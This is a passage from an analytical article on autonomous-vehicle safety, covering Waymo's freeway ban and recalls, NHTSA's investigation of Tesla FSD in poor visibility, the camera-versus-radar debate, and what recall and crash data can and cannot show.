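The problem continued after the June update. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a section of US Route 101 near Burlingame that was closed for roadworks, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy*. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars during a traffic break, in which police slow or stop all the traffic behind them.

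California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. The restriction covers Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). The DMV called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides everywhere it had offered them, including Phoenix, Austin and Miami.

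On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for cars that may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes the company as saying that these events caused no collisions or injuries and that it was still working on the remedy.

The ban and the nationwide pause were still in place on 23 November, and Waymo had given no date for a return. Its cars still carried passengers on ordinary streets. The company could also keep testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, according to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* (2026).

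### An officer hidden from view

The other November recall concerns intersections where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. According to The Straits Times, it followed a collision in which a Waymo car was obeying an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The company finished updating its cars on 6 November.

The car had evidently detected the officer and interpreted the signal correctly, so the failure came later. One likely explanation is that the software treated the instruction as valid only while the officer was visible. A person would remember the signal when a truck blocked the view. Uber's software had a similar weakness in the fatal Tempe crash, where it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions each time it reclassified her.

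Keeping the instruction for longer is also dangerous, because the officer may signal the car to stop while the truck blocks the view. Software that keeps "go" for ten seconds could drive the car into traffic the officer has just released from another direction. A cautious design would store the fact that an officer is controlling the intersection, but wait for a new signal before entering it.

### Cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on

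Waymo's school-bus recall, by contrast, apparently did not result from a detection failure. US drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, since children may be crossing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing.

The cause was a conflict between the rule that cars wait for school buses and a rule that they not hold up priority vehicles, which include school buses. The software could classify a car waiting for a bus as blocking it, and drive on to clear the path. The second rule had not caused this behaviour before August 2025, when Waymo changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The new predictions sometimes triggered the rule at the wrong moment, which better sensors would not have prevented.

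Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with its cars passing stopped school buses, and of no collisions. It updated its cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and decided on the recall in December. A year later, NHTSA opened a recall query covering nearly 3,000 cars after many more reports of the same behaviour. The Straits Times reported that most of these later violations happened after Waymo had announced the remedy. They may have the same cause as the earlier ones or a different one, such as a failure to recognize the stop arm, and the query should help establish which.

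### Tesla's low-visibility crashes

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Tesla's FSD to an engineering analysis (EA26002). The investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. The agency was also reviewing six more recent incidents. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the suspected defect is in the software that should recognize when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras and then warn the driver.

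In the crashes the agency reviewed, this software did not recognize the poor visibility or gave no alert "until immediately before the crash occurred". Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The two failures make each other worse because if the cameras cannot detect a stationary van, only the driver can prevent a crash, and a driver who receives no warning may assume that FSD will respond to the van.

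A warning also has to come early enough for the driver to stop. If a car is travelling at 30 m/s (67 mph) towards a stopped vehicle, a driver who needs 2 seconds to react covers 60 m before braking, and the car needs another 64 m to stop if it slows at 7 m/s². The alert would have to sound at least 124 m away, or about 4 seconds before the car would reach the vehicle without braking.

Tesla began developing an update to the warning software on 28 June 2024, the day after it notified the agency of a fatal crash that had happened in November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

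In its letter of July 2026, NHTSA asked why Tesla had changed an alert about degraded performance from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. It also asked for the numbers of correct warnings, false warnings and misses. These are the right figures to request because reducing misses in a warning system, as in any detector, tends to increase false alarms. NHTSA also asked whether changes Tesla made to reduce needless braking in poor visibility had led to more misses, and gave the company until 23 September to complete its answer to that question (NHTSA, 2026).

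NHTSA had not published an outcome by early December 2026. Outsiders may learn little until it does, because Tesla can ask the agency to keep its answers confidential. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that one reply from Tesla was entirely confidential.

Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Cones, flares and emergency lights marked the closure. The driver reportedly told investigators he had been asleep with FSD on, but they had not confirmed that it was active, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). Until investigators examine the car's data, the crash is not evidence of how well FSD detects a patrol car.

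### Cameras alone, or with radar and lidar

Tesla began removing radar from its driver-assistance system in mid-2021. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued that "vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio). He added that people drive with their eyes and brains, so cameras and neural networks should be able to do the same. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes him and replies that a car has no reason to limit itself to human senses when radar still works in conditions that blind a camera.

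Musk's claim about noise can be true. Suppose a camera and a radar both estimate the distance to a car ahead, with independent errors, and the software averages the two estimates. The typical error of the average is

combined error = √[(camera weight × camera error)² + (radar weight × radar error)²]

In this invented example, the camera's typical error is 1 m in clear air and 10 m in fog, while the radar's is always 2 m.

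| Weights (camera, radar) | Error in clear air | Error in fog |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone (1, 0) | 1.0 m | 10 m |
| Equal (0.5, 0.5) | 1.1 m | 5.1 m |
| Best for clear air (0.8, 0.2) | 0.9 m | 8.0 m |
| Best for fog (0.04, 0.96) | 1.9 m | 2.0 m |

If the camera and radar are weighted equally, adding the radar makes the estimate slightly worse in clear air, as Musk argued. Adding it with the right weights improves the estimate a little in clear air and greatly in fog, but the software has to detect the fog to choose those weights. A car with radar therefore also needs software that recognizes when its cameras are impaired, and NHTSA suspects that Tesla's cars lack such software.

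The comparison with human drivers shows that vision can in principle be enough to drive at a human standard, but not that current cameras and networks reach that standard. People also have serious crashes in fog, and careful drivers slow down or pull over. A camera-only car could be acceptably safe in fog if it did the same in time.

In April 2025, Tesla stated that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of performance from glare, according to the summary in NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary evaluation. The name suggests software that uses the sensor's raw readings, which can contain detail that ordinary image processing discards. This could help with low sun, but it would do much less in fog or dust, where light from the obstacle scatters before it reaches the camera.

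Experience with other cars supports neither side completely. In the IIHS night tests, a Subaru with two cameras and no forward radar did far better than two cars that had radar, but those tests took place in clear air. Waymo's cars have hit chains and entered closed lanes even though they carry cameras, radar and lidar. Most of those failures seem to have come from how the software interpreted or responded to a scene, so they are weak evidence about which sensors work in fog. Fog scatters laser light too, so Jalopnik goes too far in claiming that poor visibility has little effect on lidar. The case for radar is stronger because fog and dust hardly affect its much longer waves.

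Tesla's own engineers may have studied the limits of a camera-only system. One of the papers Tesla gave NHTSA was titled "Radar Saves Us". In its July letter, the agency called the paper particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of those limits and asked for the tests and internal messages behind it. The title suggests an argument for radar, but the paper's contents are not public.

### The limits of recall data

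The number of vehicles in a recall shows how many cars had the software, not how often it failed. In each of the six reports, the manufacturer estimated that 100% of the vehicles had the defect. Waymo's figures rose from 1,212 to 3,871 largely because its fleet grew. Zoox's fell from 270 to 105, but the first recall also included test cars with drivers, so the drop doesn't indicate that its software improved.

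Collision counts are more informative, but they don't show how many times cars encountered the hazard. Sixteen collisions with chains and gates would be a poor record in 1,000 encounters but a very good one in a million. In the Tesla investigation, NHTSA asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode. That would help, but mileage in fog, dust or strong glare would be more useful.

Manufacturers write the recall reports and decide how to describe the defect. Phrases such as "and/or" can reflect real uncertainty or caution about admitting a specific fault. A report is strong evidence that a problem existed, because a company has little reason to invent one. It is much weaker evidence of the cause or of how well the remedy works.

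A company may file more recalls because it looks harder for problems, so a simple count of recalls could make the company with better records look less safe. Zoox recalled its whole fleet after one event without injuries, and it could check its records for similar events because it operates every car itself. Tesla, whose cars belong to its customers, told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labels had prevented it from uniformly identifying all relevant crashes, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA also questioned Tesla, in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), about crashes that the company had reported several months or more after they happened.

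Incidents after a recall can help show whether the remedy worked. Waymo cars hit a chain, entered closed freeway lanes and passed stopped school buses after the company had released updates for each problem, so the updates were incomplete. They may still have lowered the failure rate, since the fleet was growing and each car had more opportunities to fail.

### Comparisons with human drivers

Waymo claims that its cars do better than statistically comparable human drivers and drastically reduce crashes that cause injuries, according to The Straits Times. This could well be true despite the recalls. Common types of crash make up most of the total, and automated cars should avoid many of them because they have no driver who might drink, text or fall asleep.

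Automated cars can crash less often than human drivers overall but hit one kind of hazard more often. Suppose that over a certain distance, human drivers have 1,000 crashes, one of them with a chain, and automated cars have 200, ten of them with chains. The automated cars would have 80% fewer crashes but hit chains ten times as often. Waymo's comparison therefore doesn't resolve NHTSA's concern about collisions with visible objects that a competent driver would avoid.

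An independent check would need crash reports and mileage verified by someone other than Waymo, along with data on human drivers on the same kinds of road. It would also have to count crashes the same way for both groups, because operators of automated cars report even light contacts to NHTSA, while human drivers often don't report scrapes. Crashes with injuries are easier to compare because drivers are more likely to report them.

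Tesla's claims are harder to evaluate. On 3 December 2026, Musk said supervised FSD was seven times safer than manual driving (Teslarati, *Tesla Assisted Driving gets partial approval in China, but it's still hands-on*, 2026). A human driver supervises FSD and can take over before it makes a mistake, so the figure describes the driver and software together. Drivers may also switch FSD off in fog or heavy rain, which would add some of the most dangerous miles to the manual total.

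Tesla promises better detection of road debris and chains in its release notes for FSD version 15, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). It also claims a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions, but doesn't explain what counts as critical or on which roads it measured the rate. Even if accurate, the figure doesn't measure how many chains the software still misses.
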